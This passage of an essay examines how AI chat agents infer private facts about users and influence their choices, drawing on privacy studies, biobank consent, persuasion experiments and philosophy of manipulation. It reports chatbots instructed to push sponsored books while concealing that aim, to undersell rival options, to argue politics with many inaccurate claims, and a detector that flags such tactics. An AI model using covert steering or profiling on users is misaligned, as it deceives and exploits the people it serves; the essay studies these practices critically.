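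The third step can combine weak clues into a strong guess. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of users have diabetes, and that they are five times as likely as other users to ask whether they're allowed potatoes. Marta's first question then raises the probability that she has diabetes from 10% to about 36%. If users with diabetes are also three times as likely to want a cake without sugar, her second question raises it to about 63%.

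This calculation treats the two clues as independent. They wouldn't be if Marta were on a low-carb diet, which would explain both. The cake might also be for her sister, and Marta might be up at 3 a.m. because she works nights.

Researchers already instruct models to take steps like these. In the *InferPriv* (2026) test, a model reads one message and guesses up to three private facts about the writer. The instructions treat a requested meal, or being busy at a certain time, as an observable detail from which to guess a private fact. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) prompts a model to list as many of a user's attributes as it can, including those merely implied, and to phrase each as a stable trait. A model following that prompt could easily turn a single question about potatoes into "avoids starch".

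In Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations*, Jennifer King, who led the study of six American developers' privacy policies, describes where profiling might lead. A user asks for low-sugar or heart-friendly dinners, and an algorithm classifies her as medically vulnerable. She starts seeing ads for medications, and the information might eventually reach an insurer. King presents this as a realistic scenario, not a documented case.

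### How good are the guesses?

In 2023, it was news that language models could infer personal details from what people write. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for facts such as age, location and income. The models' first guesses were right up to 85% of the time. In one example, a commenter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that they were in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

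The researchers determined the "right" answers by reading the comments themselves, so the 85% measures the models' agreement with careful human readers. They also picked forums where people were likely to reveal such things. Their more lasting finding may be that the models did the work for about a hundredth of what human readers would have cost.

A newer study, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), uses real ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The researchers removed messages in which people described themselves, then had a model guess personal details from the rest. The table compares the model's scores with those for always guessing the most common answer. A perfect score is 1.

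| Fact | Model | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Most Brazilians were easy to identify because they wrote in Portuguese. Income was harder to infer, with a score of 0.56 among 212 of the Indian users. The model also relied on stereotypes. It tended to treat technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and it classed about half of the women as men. It didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A user whom a system misclassifies has still been profiled, and may find a wrong guess harder to detect than a correct one.

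Wang and Keedy's team studied more intimate facts, but with simulated users. One model played 240 people seeking mental health support, based on real answers to an American health survey, and was told to keep personal information private by default. Another model could infer 33–41% of the 21 facts in each person's profile, and its first guesses were right 76.5% of the time. Real people may drop hints differently from a model playing them, though the simulated users revealed about as much overall as real counselling clients.

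In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to infer people's motives from screenshots of their computers, taken over at least four days. A model described what each person did, grouped actions that seemed to share a motive or to conflict, and then searched for patterns across days. For example, it linked one man's repeated checks of his Instagram likes, his competitive coding rankings and his peers' salaries, and inferred that he often judged himself by comparison with others.

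Nine participants rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3. For accuracy, these inferences scored 1.30 and the plainer statements from an earlier method scored 1.72, a difference that could be due to chance. For revealing something important about the participants, the inferences scored 1.17 and the plainer statements −0.37. A participant in a second study thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach one of the conclusions.

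These results are impressive, but the participants judged accuracy themselves, and people readily accept general statements about their own character. The system also overinterpreted, treating one man's cooking with friends as a problem for his research and drawing conclusions about a woman it had observed only during spring break. It had far more data than a chat provides, though an agent with access to someone's email and calendar might come closer.

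Guesses about personality from a single conversation are weaker. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three models on interviews with 555 Americans. The correlation between the models' guesses and people's own answers was 0.27 at most, or about 7% of the variation. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a higher average correlation of 0.37 from job interviews. On this evidence, a system is much more likely to be right about which country Marta lives in than about whether she is conscientious.

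### Consenting to guesses nobody can foresee

The computer scientist Solon Barocas and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum think inference defeats consent. They argue in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014) that companies can't tell people in advance what they will do with data when its value lies in uses nobody has thought of yet. When Marta asks for a stew, even the provider may not know what next year's model will be able to infer from her request.

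People are also bad at predicting what current models can infer. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which of eight facts a model could work out from each. In one text, someone who had turned 30 wrote that people then "respected me driving them around more", and a model inferred that the writer drove a taxi. Participants correctly identified the inferable fact 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. Even after learning what the fact was, they hid it in only 28% of their rewrites of the texts.

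Participants also often expected models to infer things that the models couldn't. So Marta may well suspect that a provider can learn a lot from her chats, even if she doesn't know what. That suspicion could be enough for consent, which doesn't usually require a person to foresee every result. A guess alone doesn't necessarily wrong her either, as when the pharmacist guesses at her budget. So her inability to foresee what will happen is a stronger objection to unknown *uses* than to unknown inferences.

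### How biobanks handle unknown uses

Biobanks store blood, tissue and health data for research, and donors can't know which studies will use their samples. Many biobanks rely on *broad consent*. As *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* explains, a donor agrees once to future, unspecified research, and an ethics committee usually reviews each new use. Teaching slides from the NIH, the main American agency for medical research, distinguish broad consent from *blanket consent*, which sets no limits.

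*Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes broad consent as consent to governance. The donor agrees to let a particular body approve studies under particular rules, rather than approving each one herself. Critics reply that this is still too vague to be informed consent.

The case of the Havasupai tribe shows why the rules matter. *The moral concerns of biobank donors* recounts that researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the tribe for diabetes research. The consent was broad enough to cover any "behavioral/medical" research. The tribe later discovered that researchers had also used the blood for other studies, and the case became a well-known controversy.

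Several safeguards make broad consent easier to defend. *Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen* says the biobank's overall aims and governance must stay the same. *A blank check or a global public good?* describes international guidelines that say sharing samples mustn't harm donors' rights or welfare. Medical Xpress' *Workshop on the use of biospecimens calls for broad initial consent* (2015) reports that the workshop proposed a website where donors could follow the research and opt out.

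| Safeguard | Biobanks | AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| Limited purposes | Research within stated aims | Broad purposes, such as improving services |
| Independent approval | An ethics committee usually reviews each new use | No large provider appears to seek this |
| Stable rules | Aims and governance stay the same | The company can change its terms |
| Protection from harm | Uses mustn't harm donors' rights or welfare | Terms leave much of the risk with users |
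| Information about uses | Recommended where feasible | Users can see saved memories, but rarely other inferences |
| A way out | Proposed website with an opt-out | Settings for some uses |

Providers offer parts of this, and European regulators supervise them, but regulators have mostly stepped in after a practice began. Users therefore give providers something closer to blanket consent. Biobank donors also decide separately to donate, whereas Marta only asked what to cook. Still, the biobank comparison suggests that people can consent to unknown uses. A provider could ask users once for broad consent to profiling and let an independent committee approve each new use.

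### People who never joined the conversation

Suppose Marta writes that her sister is always thirsty and tired too, and asks whether she should get tested. A system can now guess that the sister may have diabetes. If the sister's name and address are in Marta's connected email account, the provider might be able to link the guess to the sister.

Marta's consent can't cover this, because people can give up only their own rights. She can lend a friend her car but not her sister's. Her sister hasn't consented by conduct either, since she hasn't done anything and may not know about the conversation.

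It still seems fine for Marta to ask the question. People often discuss their relatives with doctors and friends, and the agent has to consider the sister's symptoms to answer. The sister would have a much stronger complaint if the provider kept a record about her and used it for something else.

This problem isn't rare, since about 17,000 of the messages that Zaman and Garimella examined revealed something about family life or relationships. Users seem to consider such information especially sensitive. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users inferences that a model had drawn from their histories. Participants rated their comfort with the platform using inferences about their relationships at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for inferences about their interests. Sometimes the system attributed information to the account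 holder that came from someone else who shared the account.

### Inferences from similar users

A provider can also learn about Marta from people she has never met. Barocas and Nissenbaum give the example of the American retailer Target, whose analysts studied customers on its baby shower registry and found what was distinctive about their shopping. The analysts then looked for the same pattern in other customers' purchases to work out who was likely to be pregnant.

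A chatbot company could do the same with diabetes. A system could learn how questions about potatoes differ between users who say they have diabetes and everyone else, then apply the pattern to users who have never mentioned their health. Those who disclosed their diabetes might have agreed to share their own health information, but they couldn't agree on Marta's behalf. If she withheld her chats from the analysis, the pattern would hardly change. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this "the tyranny of the minority" and conclude that consent "loses its practical import".

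That conclusion goes a little too far. Learning that people with diabetes ask certain questions doesn't obviously wrong Marta, any more than a doctor wrongs her by learning from earlier patients. The company does something to her in particular only when it applies the pattern to her messages and acts on the result. It could ask for her consent at that point, and her refusal would make a difference. But she would need to know that the company was making guesses about her, and continued use gives her no way to accept some of them and refuse others.

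### The case for profiling

An agent needs to make inferences about its users to be useful. When Marta asks whether she can still eat the stew, a good reply depends on guessing that she would rather change the recipe than give up the dish. Few people would want an agent to ask permission for each guess like that. Many users also want it to remember them, so that they don't have to explain their diet every time they ask for dinner ideas.

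Deeper inferences about people can also help them. Zhao and colleagues built an agent that inferred people's motives and used them to suggest ways to help with their tasks. Twelve participants rated its suggestions 4.6 out of 7 for meeting their underlying needs, compared with 3.8 for suggestions from an agent that knew only about the task. The two agents' suggestions scored the same for immediate usefulness.

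Monteiro's participants mostly reacted to the inferences with curiosity. They rated their comfort with an inference at 4 out of 5 on average, and they were more comfortable with inferences they found useful. One said they had "consented and signed away that violation" because help with writing emails was worth more to them. This supports the view that people who keep using an agent accept some profiling. But the evidence comes from only 18 people who knew a lot about AI, and 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. The researchers also showed participants the inferences, which Marta's provider hasn't done for her.

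### Answering her or building a file

Participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use an inference and why. Their comfort ratings averaged 3.75 for the AI platform using it to improve their conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that would act for them. Monteiro and colleagues also report that participants didn't regard every prompt as permission to make lasting claims about them. One complained that the system treated something mentioned once as "a large core memory".

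This suggests a line between inferences a provider uses to answer a user and those it reuses for other purposes. On Dougherty's account of scope, Marta's question about the stew covers the guesses needed to answer it, but not a "probably diabetic" label for choosing ads. One test is whether the agent would serve her worse if the provider deleted the inference after replying. Deleting a note about her diet would make later recipes worse, while deleting an advertising label wouldn't.

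In practice, answering users is hard to separate from profiling them, partly because saved memories can serve both purposes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users. In 96% of cases, the researchers found no request from the user to remember anything. About half of the memories described the user's psychology, such as a fear of failure, and 35% of the users had health details saved, although OpenAI's policy was not to store these unless asked. Most memories closely followed what users had said, and users could review and delete them. But a health note saved to improve recipes is also useful for advertising. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also routinely combine chats with data from their other products, according to Stanford University.

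The same guess can serve both purposes in a single reply. A system that infers Marta is short of money and recommends a cheap glucose meter has helped her. But if the provider earns a commission on that meter, it has also used the guess to make a sale, and she couldn't tell that from the reply.

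## Does telling users about persuasion protect them from it?

A provider that earns a commission on Marta's glucose meter could tell her so. If she still bought the meter, that would not necessarily show that she had accepted the influence, because she might not have taken in the notice, or she might have taken it in and followed the advice just as readily as before. Researchers have recently tested how people respond to several kinds of notice.

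### The book-shopping experiment

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software secretly picked a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

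Each person used one of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search engine. The other four had a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models of the time and showed its suggestions in a row people could swipe through.

| Version of the shop | How it promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Fall in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
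| Search | Listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 points (may be chance) |
| Chat, placement only | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Chat, open persuasion | Tried to talk people into them | 61.2% | 17.9% | About 5 points |
| Chat, labelled persuasion | Did the same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5.0 points |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | Did the same while hiding the aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | About 5 points |

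Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. Models that had to hide their aim toned down their sales talk and persuaded fewer people, but still far more than placement alone did.

Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the books each person named that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. With open persuasion, only 22.3% of people reported any bias. Those who did mostly named the right books, so the main difficulty was noticing bias at all.

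Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the five versions. This suggests that people the chatbot had steered liked their books about as much as everyone else did. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created "genuine conviction", but that seems too strong, since most people in every version preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40.

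Finally, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again between the book and the dollar. In the three persuasion versions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most people didn't mind finding out, but some did.

### Why the label changed so little

The rate was 61.2% without the warning and labels and 55.5% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Judging by the paper's standard errors, the true reduction could be anything from nothing to about 12 points. The comparison is also less certain because the researchers ran the two versions a few weeks apart. But even a 12-point reduction would leave most of the chatbot's influence intact.

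One likely reason is that the labels were on the wrong books. The models praised sponsored titles lavishly, but two other habits best predicted whether someone would choose one. The models added caveats to the unsponsored books, and they described them flatly. A "Sponsored" label on one book doesn't tell a reader that the chatbot has undersold the book next to it. (The models chose these tactics themselves, so the researchers can't be sure the tactics caused the choices.)

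Participants could also do little in response to the warning, because the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online. In a real shop, someone who distrusts the assistant can read reviews.

Many people may have understood the label and wanted the book anyway, as an informed customer might. That would be good news for providers, but two results suggest it isn't the full explanation. The detection score was only 35.1% even though the labels were on the screen, and people who had seen them changed their minds after the debriefing about as often as people who hadn't. If the labels had already told them everything that mattered, the debriefing should have made little difference, although it also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, which could put anyone off a book. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot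 argued.

These results concern promotion inside the agent's answers. They are much weaker evidence about ads placed beside an answer, which is where OpenAI says ChatGPT's ads appear.

### Changing minds about politics

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. A typical version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.1 for those who disagreed at the start. A month after talking to one of the models, people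 still showed 36–42% of the original effect.

Giving the models people's existing views, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, made them only 0.43 points more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. So a provider may not need a profile of Marta to change her mind about politics. Shopping may be different, because it depends more on personal taste. In the bookshop, people were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had related it to their interests.

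Information worked best in politics. Models instructed to focus on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models instructed only to be persuasive, but they also got more wrong. The share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to focus on facts. The most persuasive combinations made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of which were inaccurate.

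The errors seem to be a by-product of saying so much. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it didn't become more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The errors are a problem for anyone who hopes to protect users with a notice, because a person who knows that a chatbot is meant to persuade her still doesn't know which seven of its 22 claims are false.

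Rand also worked on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a study in Nature by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the average shift at 2–3 points out of 100, more than political advertising usually achieves, and reports that about a third of it remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the model that supported her. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found similar effects in Canada and Poland. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

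Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that these participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so knowing about persuasion doesn't make people immune to it. But because everyone knew, the study can't show how much more the chatbots would have persuaded people who didn't know.

### Warnings that worked

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) made that comparison in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* in July, a few days before the EU's AI Act began requiring providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot followed the instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, which told it to use many facts.

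Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but the notices differed. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card and a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. A third group's card also stated that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. It named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the instructions and disclosed that the chatbot had been told to keep its goal secret. People had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the main point throughout the chat.

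People who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position. Those who saw the AI label moved 13.1 points, so the label made no real difference. It could hardly have helped, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. The fuller notice cut the shift to 6.3 points. People who saw it argued back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative.

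This notice may have worked better than the "Sponsored" label because it told people which way the chatbot would push and how, so they could discount its arguments accordingly. People also tend to have political opinions to rely on, whereas the book shoppers were often choosing between titles they didn't know. Or people may simply have disliked a chatbot that was keeping a secret from them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone in the third group saw the whole notice.

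Another approach is to warn people as the influence happens. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them ten times. For example, it described one hotel warmly and a cheaper, better-rated one in a single flat sentence. For some participants, an animated dog next to the chat barked whenever a separate AI system detected such a tactic. A short message then named the tactic and invited them to think about it.

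People followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time without the dog's warning and 53.7% of the time with it. Other versions of the warning didn't reliably help, including briefing people about the tactics beforehand and making them type a reply to the dog before they could continue.

Strangely, the dog didn't make people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and people who had the dog reported no more awareness afterwards than anyone else. They may have seen no point in flagging messages the dog had already barked at, or they may have become warier without knowing why. Each group had only about 30 people, and some of the tactics were as mild as a compliment followed by a suggestion, so the result needs repeating.

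Becoming warier isn't always an improvement either. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot was less persuasive to people who thought it was politically biased. The chatbot was trying to correct misconceptions about economics by arguing for the consensus among academic economists, and it had instructions not to make up evidence. People who discounted what it said may have kept a false belief.

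### Influence that nobody intended

These notices all disclose someone's aim, but an agent can change people's minds even when nobody intends it to. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had British adults talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some versions had instructions to maintain one of those positions and another had no position to defend, but none had instructions to persuade. People who talked to the version without a position still became more favourable to feminism.

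An honest provider of that version would have had no persuasive intent to disclose, but it could still have tested the model and told users which way it tends to shift people's views. That would be more useful than telling them "this chatbot has no agenda", which might be true and still mislead them.

### Willing participants and short chats

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part in research, and the book shoppers had told the recruitment company that they were willing to join studies involving deception. Marta, who only wanted to know about stew, may be less suspicious than someone who expects researchers to deceive them, or less patient with a chatbot that lectures her. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also required people to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas a real user could close the window after reading the card. A notice might therefore protect some people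 by prompting them to leave, which this experiment couldn't measure.

Most of the exposures were also short. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare longer record, in which 770 Italians each had four weekly conversations with the same model. But 2,644 people had registered, so the record leaves out most of them. None of these experiments resembles years of use with an agent that remembers its user. Over that time, trust could grow, and people could stop noticing a banner that is always there.

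The experiments also mostly measure how many people changed their minds, which is sometimes the right outcome. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that AI conversations weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought the AI was human. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, tested talking avatars, including a beluga whale, that discussed the environmental cost of packaging. People who talked to any of the avatars picked more sustainable products in a mock shop than people who used a text chatbot with the same facts. If an agent persuades Marta to check her blood sugar more often, a warning that makes her ignore that advice harms her.

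### Knowing enough to consent

Whether people resist persuasion is not a sufficient test of whether they understood a notice about it. Someone can know that a salesman works on commission and still be persuaded to buy the car. On Millum and Bromwich's account, consent needs a shared understanding of what the other party may do, and people who have that understanding can still be easy to persuade. Conversely, the barking dog made people less likely to follow the chatbot, but there is no sign that they better understood what the chatbot was doing.

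A better test is whether people can say afterwards what the agent was trying to do, and whether learning what they missed would change their decision. The "Sponsored" label did poorly on both. The card that quoted the chatbot's instructions did much better on the first, since people who read it were clearly more aware that someone had tried to persuade them. So a notice can give users much of the understanding they need to consent, but only if it states what the agent is trying to get them to do and how.

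The notices Marta is likely to get are much vaguer. One says that she is talking to an AI, which she already knows. Another, in terms of use she has never opened, says that the answers may be wrong, which doesn't help her work out whether someone has paid to influence them. If her provider earned a commission on this meter and had told the agent to favour it over cheaper ones, it could say so beside the recommendation. Nobody seems to have tested such a blunt notice in a shop, and few companies would be eager to.

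## Can a person consent to being influenced by an AI agent?

A blunt notice about the commission would let Marta accept or refuse the agent's influence. But influence needs her consent only if it would otherwise wrong her, and much of it wouldn't. If a stranger in the pharmacy queue points out that the test strips will cost her far more than the meter, and she changes her mind about which meter to buy, he hasn't wronged her. An agent that gives her the same reason hasn't wronged her either.

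Philosophers who believe in a right against interference with the mind disagree about how much it covers. *The Right to Mental Autonomy Its Nature and Scope* defines it as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons. On this definition, arguing with someone respects the right, but drugging her violates it, as does any other "nonrational" intervention. That seems too broad, because a nurse's kind voice makes patients readier to take her advice, although it isn't a reason to take it. If an agent needed Marta's permission to sound friendly, a nurse would need her patients' permission to sound kind.

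Douglas's *Protecting Minds* defends a narrower right, which covers only some of the ways to change a person's mind through processes that don't respond to the relevant reasons. His examples include subliminal images and loot boxes, which are random prizes that condition people to keep playing a computer game. *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (Douglas 2024) supports the right with cases that seem wrong, and argues that five rival explanations leave part of the wrongness unexplained.

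Marta can't think about what an agent leaves out of a conversation, such as the praise that the bookshop chatbots withheld from unsponsored books. Conversation might seem safer than it is because of a common assumption, described in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, that people have the most control over influences they consciously perceive, because they can think about what they see and hear.

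Providers can't adopt a settled practice from medicine, either. Forsberg, Douglas and Savulescu (2025) note in *Is consent to psychological interventions less important than consent to bodily interventions?* that people discuss the need for valid consent much less for psychological interventions than for bodily ones.

### Hidden influence and faulty influence

Manipulation is the usual name for influence that needs an excuse, but philosophers disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an influential account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of".

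In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle describes manipulation as an attempt to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello in this sense when he makes him jealous without cause. Noggle has since extended the account to include pressure that gets people to act against their own better judgement.

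The two accounts can give opposite answers. Suppose Marta's agent always mentions the healthier of two dinners last, because people tend to choose the one they heard last. This influence is hidden, but Noggle might not object to it, because Marta ends up with a sensible dinner and no false beliefs. If the agent instead openly tries to make her feel guilty for preferring the cheaper meter, the influence isn't hidden, but the guilt doesn't fit the situation.

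The table adds two other accounts of manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King count some pressure between persuasion and coercion as manipulation. Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are careless about whether their influence reveals good reasons.

| Account | What the agent would need permission for | Difficulty with the account |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Ordering dinners so that Marta picks the healthy one without noticing why | Nagging and guilt trips are usually obvious |
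| Faulty influence (Noggle) | Making her feel guilty about the cheaper meter | It's disputed whether all pressure works by causing a mistake |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | Sounding hurt when she says goodbye | It leaves out trickery |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | Using whatever sells, whether or not it gives her a reason to buy | Someone has to decide how much care is enough |

Klenk's account seems to fit AI agents best. A provider might let software try thousands of replies and keep the ones after which users stay longest. The software could end up using guilt trips that no employee designed, so there may be no manipulator under a theory that requires an intention to mislead. Under Klenk's theory, we can still criticise the provider for not checking.

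According to *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024), Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a distinct wrong, and thinks it wrongs someone only when it infringes some other right they have against interference. She thinks a saleswoman does nothing wrong by showing a customer the suits first so that the ties look cheap afterwards, and neither does a basketball player who taunts her opponent into a risky shot. Parmer replies that the morality of such tactics is controversial, and that where they are acceptable, the conventions of a competition may explain why. If Parmer is right, such tactics are harder to defend when an AI agent uses them than when a salesperson does. Shoppers know that a saleswoman wants to sell them something, but there is no convention that an assistant giving advice about diabetes is competing with its user.

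### Hypnosis, magic shows and nagging on request

People often agree to be manipulated, or at least to be influenced in ways that would be manipulative if they hadn't agreed. A smoker pays a hypnotist to plant suggestions. Someone afraid of spiders lets a therapist treat the fear with techniques the patient doesn't fully understand. A runner tells his coach to shame him when he slows down, and an audience buys tickets to watch a magician mislead them.

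Some people even ask for help that exploits their own biases. Most of us hate losing something more than we enjoy gaining it, so Marta could ask her agent to warn her each evening that she is about to lose her streak of daily blood sugar checks, and to make her feel guilty if she puts the check off. The guilt might be out of proportion, and she might be annoyed, but the agent would be doing what she asked.

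The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports part of this case. It suggests that playing on an audience's emotions in a drama, or misdirecting an opponent in a game, may not be wrong at all. It also cites Sarah Buss, who argues that an autonomous person wouldn't necessarily reject all manipulation, since courtship often involves a good deal of it. So at least some people can consent to being influenced by a machine. If a smoker can permit a hypnotist's suggestions, it's hard to see why she couldn't permit the same suggestions from an AI agent.

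These arrangements have several things in common:

- The person knows the purpose of the influence, even if she doesn't know the technique.
- She and the influencer want the same result. The magician and his audience both want the audience fooled.
- She can leave easily.
- The influence has limits. A stage pickpocket gives the watch back at the end of the act.

A shared goal doesn't by itself make an AI agent's influence acceptable. According to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), persuasion towards something good, such as healthier behaviour, is still a problem if it bypasses a person's reasoning or consent. For example, someone who cured a stranger of smoking by hypnotising them without asking would still need to justify it.

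The easy exit needs a qualification too, because people sometimes want giving up to be harder. Ulysses told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begged for release. Marta might tell her agent not to accept "I'll do it tomorrow". Such an instruction can be valid consent, but it should expire, and she should be able to cancel it when she is calm.

Marta's chat about the stew largely meets the criteria on this list. She knows the purpose of the reply, the agent is working toward the same goal she is, an edible dinner that suits her diabetes, and she can close the tab. But the agent hardly needs her permission to answer that question honestly.

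Continued use is much less convincing as consent when the agent steers a user towards a meter because of a commission. She doesn't know the agent's purpose and only partly shares its goal, since she wants a good meter and the provider wants a profitable sale. She can leave at any time, but leaving won't restore the opinion she held before. The influence also has no clear limit, because the same conversation covers a recipe, a diagnosis and a purchase, with no sign that a sales pitch has begun. Continued use is therefore most convincing as consent when the influence needs little or no consent.

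### Objection 1: hidden influence can't be disclosed and stay hidden

To consent to something, a person has to know what she is permitting. Hidden influence works only while she doesn't know about it, so she can't have consented to it if it works.

The problem with this argument is that a person can know that something will happen without knowing when or how. People at a magic show know the magician will mislead them but not how, and someone can tell her friends she'd love a surprise party without knowing when they'll throw it. In the same way, Marta could agree that her agent will sometimes use techniques she won't notice to get her to check her blood sugar, provided it shows her a list of them at the end of each month.

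Disclosure also weakens influence less than the objection implies. The bookshop's chatbot kept selling sponsored books after people were warned, so providers can't claim that honesty would make persuasion impossible. If a provider's technique does fail once people hear about it, the provider has some reason to doubt that they would have agreed to it.

### Objection 2: the influence may produce the consent

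Suppose the agent spends a month telling Marta how much better its advice would be if she switched on personalised ads. She switches them on, and the provider cites the setting as proof that she agreed to be influenced, even though the agent's influence led her to change it.

The agent's earlier influence on her can't be enough of an objection, because almost all our preferences come partly from outside us, as Pettigrew points out on the Blog of the APA. He is interested in how that influence works. In his example, Holt never wanted children but has one because of unjust social pressure. Looking after the child makes Holt pay close attention to what parenting involves, and Holt comes to value it. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks that consent is fully effective.

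Pettigrew contrasts Holt with someone who agrees to risky surgery because everything around her, from schoolbooks to films, has taught her that a life without work is worthless. She is free to think it over, but her society hasn't given her access to other ways of thinking. He regards her consent as less than fully effective.

An agent could do either of these things to Marta, though its pressure would normally be much milder. If it persuades her to keep a food diary for two weeks and she finds she likes it, she has learned about food diaries by keeping one. If it tells her only the advantages of personalised ads, and she relies on it for most of what she knows about them, she is more like the surgical patient. Here too, it would help if the provider asked for her consent on a plain screen instead of through the agent, as long as it asked before the influence started and also explained the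 reasons to refuse.

*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a longer-term version of this problem, the "autonomy trap". A person who consents to training on her data may be authorising systems that will later shape her choices or narrow her options. The paper calls this paradoxical, but people often choose to limit their future freedom, for example by taking out a mortgage. Training is different because Marta can't foresee what a future model will do, whereas a borrower can read how much she will owe. One user's data will also have very little effect on the model.

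### Objection 3: framing effects undermine consent

Many patients who would accept an operation with a 90% survival rate would refuse one with a 10% death rate, though the odds are the same. Jason Hanna argues that if rewording the same facts would change a patient's answer in this way, her consent isn't valid. If he's right, an agent that can choose its words for each user could never be sure of getting valid consent from anyone prone to changing their answer this way.

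Luke Gelinas replies in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* that a choice isn't invalid just because the person is prone to reverse it. Eric Chwang agrees with Hanna that framing can undermine medical consent but thinks doctors can remove the effect by helping patients see past the framing.

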